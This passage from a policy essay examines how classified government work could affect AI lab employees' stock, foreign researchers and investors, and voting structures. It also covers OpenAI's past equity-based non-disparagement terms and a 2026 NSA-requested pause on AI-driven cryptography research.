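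The usual reply is that only the small team adapting a model to secret data needs clearances, as xAI's job postings suggest. A foreign researcher outside that team would keep her salary and stock.

This works as long as the classified part is small. If the government classified the training methods themselves, a large part of the research staff might have to stop work. A foreign researcher would then depend on the company to find her another job, since becoming a citizen usually takes years.

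Some foreign researchers might leave before any rule forced them out. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025 after less than a year. He attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation, but said most of his reasons had nothing to do with China. Most of any stock grant would still have been unvested, so he was probably willing to give up a large sum.

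### Foreign investors

Employee share sales have helped foreign investors acquire OpenAI stock. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, were among the buyers in the October 2025 tender. SoftBank's total stake, acquired mostly by investing directly in the company, reached about 11 percent at the end of that year, more than twice the 5 percent threshold on the government's foreign ownership form.

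SoftBank's stake would not stop OpenAI from doing classified work. The security agency might accept a board resolution, or require a security control agreement if SoftBank could appoint a director. Employees would keep their stock in either case.

OpenAI bought the shares itself in its 2026 buyback, so the deal added no new foreign owners. It also spent $7 billion that could have paid for computing power. A cleared company that wanted to keep foreign buyers out of its tenders would need other investors with several billion dollars to spend, or would have to buy the shares itself.

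Anthropic also has large foreign investors. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund co-led its February 2026 funding round, and MGX and Qatar's sovereign fund have also invested. But its largest corporate holders are American. Amazon owned nearly 15 percent at the IPO and Google about 14 percent, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic's voting structure could produce a stranger entry on the form. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. The shares have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that employees and founders together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board.

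Anthropic's foreign employees probably own more than 5 percent of Class E, unless its workforce is almost entirely American. If they do, the company would have to report ordinary researchers as foreign holders of voting stock. Their votes are too limited and scattered to control the company, so a remedy should be simple, perhaps a rule barring Class E holders from voting on anything involving classified contracts.

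The seven co-founders share a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so the security agency would care much more about their citizenship than about that of an engineer with Class E stock.

### What secrecy would cost shareholders

Anthropic reported that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year. Its stock is valuable because investors expect it to keep selling better models to companies like these. If an agency kept a new model secret, Anthropic could not sell that model to them. Palantir can avoid most of this problem because its classified customers buy software that it also sells to others.

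The government may already be doing something similar. The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" that companies had not yet released. It did not identify the models or their makers, which makes the lost sales impossible to estimate.

A researcher would bear part of that loss without any say in the decision. If delaying a model cut the share price by 20 percent, a researcher with $10 million of RSUs would lose $2 million. The Invention Secrecy Act lets inventors claim compensation for damage caused by a government order to keep a patent application secret. The act does not cover a model that a company never tried to patent, and even if it did, the claim would belong to the company rather than its staff.

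Secret work might also raise the share price. A large government contract brings in revenue, and a company may learn things by solving hard problems for an intelligence agency that improve its commercial products, if it can use them without revealing secrets. SpaceX became very valuable while launching spy satellites, but it could sell the same rocket to anyone, whereas a secret AI model would have only one customer.

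Instead of more stock, the company could offer the secret team cash bonuses for meeting the agency's goals, or a fixed share of the profit on the contract. Neither would depend on a commercial release. In-Q-Tel pays its investment staff a similar bonus, alongside their stakes in startups. The payments would still count toward the pay cap on a cost-type contract, and they would have to be large to compete with stock that might double in a year.

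Losing the government's favor can also threaten the value of employees' stock. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic executives told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year. Employees' stock still rose in value as investors raised the company's valuation. By June its expected valuation was $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, compared with $380 billion in February.

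### Staff who can afford to refuse

To do classified work, a researcher has to consent to a clearance investigation and accept lifelong limits on what she can say about the work. Someone with $20 million of vested stock can refuse both and retire. Anthropic let staff sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, so even its recent millionaires could cash out some of their wealth.

AI researchers have turned down military work before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. She thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without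 human approval.

These objections were about the work, and nobody needed to be rich to make them. Wealth mainly makes it easier to act on an objection. The seven Anthropic co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to Fore, so a larger grant might not change their minds much about a secret program.

A classified program that needed 200 people from a company with thousands of employees could recruit those who found the work important or interesting. Stock might make that easier, since someone who is financially secure can choose a secret project over a more public career. But the company loses the ability to assign a particular person when its employees are wealthy enough to refuse. If only five people understand how to train a certain kind of model and three of them refuse, an extra $2 million each may not persuade them.

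### Stock as a reason to keep quiet

OpenAI once used employees' equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people leaving the company could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to disparage it. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, had left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman then wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox later published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers, including incorporation papers with Altman's signature.

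Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an agreement not to criticize the company. It also released most of those who had signed from that promise. People who had stayed quiet for fear of losing money could then speak.

OpenAI could also exert pressure by deciding who could sell in its tenders. Company documents allowed it to exclude former employees, and CNBC reported that it had capped their sales at $2 million in an earlier tender, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. In June 2024, OpenAI said it would treat the two groups alike. SpaceX kept a similar power over its former employees until its IPO.

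Most of this equity took the form of "profit participation units," which OpenAI gave staff at the time instead of ordinary stock. The units were rights to a share of future profits. They rose in value with each funding round, and staff sold them in tenders, much like shares. Replacing stock with profit-sharing would therefore not solve the problem if the company could still cancel the payments or control who could cash out.

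Classified work would make it harder to notice when a company uses equity to pressure researchers. A cleared researcher who thought a secret model was unsafe could not tell a reporter. She could tell an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, and her secrecy agreement could not lawfully stop her. But if her company then excluded her from a tender offer, outsiders would struggle to judge whether it was retaliating, because they could not see what she had reported.

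A contract could remove most of the company's power by barring it from cancelling vested equity and requiring it to give everyone with vested stock the same access to sales. An agency could insist on those terms before signing. The company would still decide who received new grants and promotions. A public listing also helps because Anthropic's staff can sell vested shares on the exchange once their lock-up ends, even if the company dislikes their opinions.

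### The pause on code-breaking research

The cryptography dispute of late 2026 was an early sign of how the government might restrict frontier research without hiring the researchers or buying the company's product. In July, Anthropic was still publishing cryptography research. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

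Researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government. The NSA then asked the companies to pause the research, The New York Times reported on December 3. According to Geo News's anonymous sources, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

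In their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They did not mention a pause. They called the search for weaknesses good practice and quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. In a podcast the next day, Altman was more favorable to government control, saying it was properly the government's job to decide who sees such work and when.

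None of the December reports mentions a researcher who had to sell stock or lost any. The companies restricted access, and the researchers presumably stayed on the payroll with their stock still vesting. Shareholders paid for the delay. If 20 researchers who each cost $3 million a year had done nothing for two months, the cost would have been $10 million, a trivial sum for any of the three companies. A two-month pause on all research would cost much more.

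If the sources are right, Anthropic went public during the pause, and investors did not know about it. The SEC's exception for classified information would not automatically apply, because a discovery by private researchers does not become classified just because an agency asks them to keep it quiet. Anthropic would have to judge whether the finding or the pause mattered to investors. With $17.0 billion of quarterly revenue from other work, it could reasonably conclude that neither did.

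The researchers who made the discoveries had a related problem, because they knew something that mattered a great deal to owners of assets other than Anthropic stock. Those who sold Anthropic shares on November 19 probably knew nothing that would have moved the share price much, but bitcoin fell sharply when the NSA and several companies announced on December 2 that important encryption methods were weaker than people had thought. Nothing in the reporting suggests that any researcher traded on the findings. But a company's usual rules on trading its own stock would not necessarily have covered bitcoin, so a secret program would need broader rules.

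The clearance requirement would be harder to carry out than the pause. Companies normally get clearances to see the government's secrets, but here their own staff had produced the information. The current executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended a formal rule or how it would enforce one.

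An NSA contract could solve part of the legal problem by turning the research into government work. The agency would pay for it, the company could put its American cryptographers through the clearance process, and the cryptographers would keep their stock, as Palantir's engineers do. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

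The companies' foreign cryptographers would be worse off. One of Reuters' sources said some of them could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A cryptographer in that position could not read or extend a proof she had written. Her RSUs would keep vesting as long as her company had other work for her, and a competitor abroad could offer to let her continue the research.
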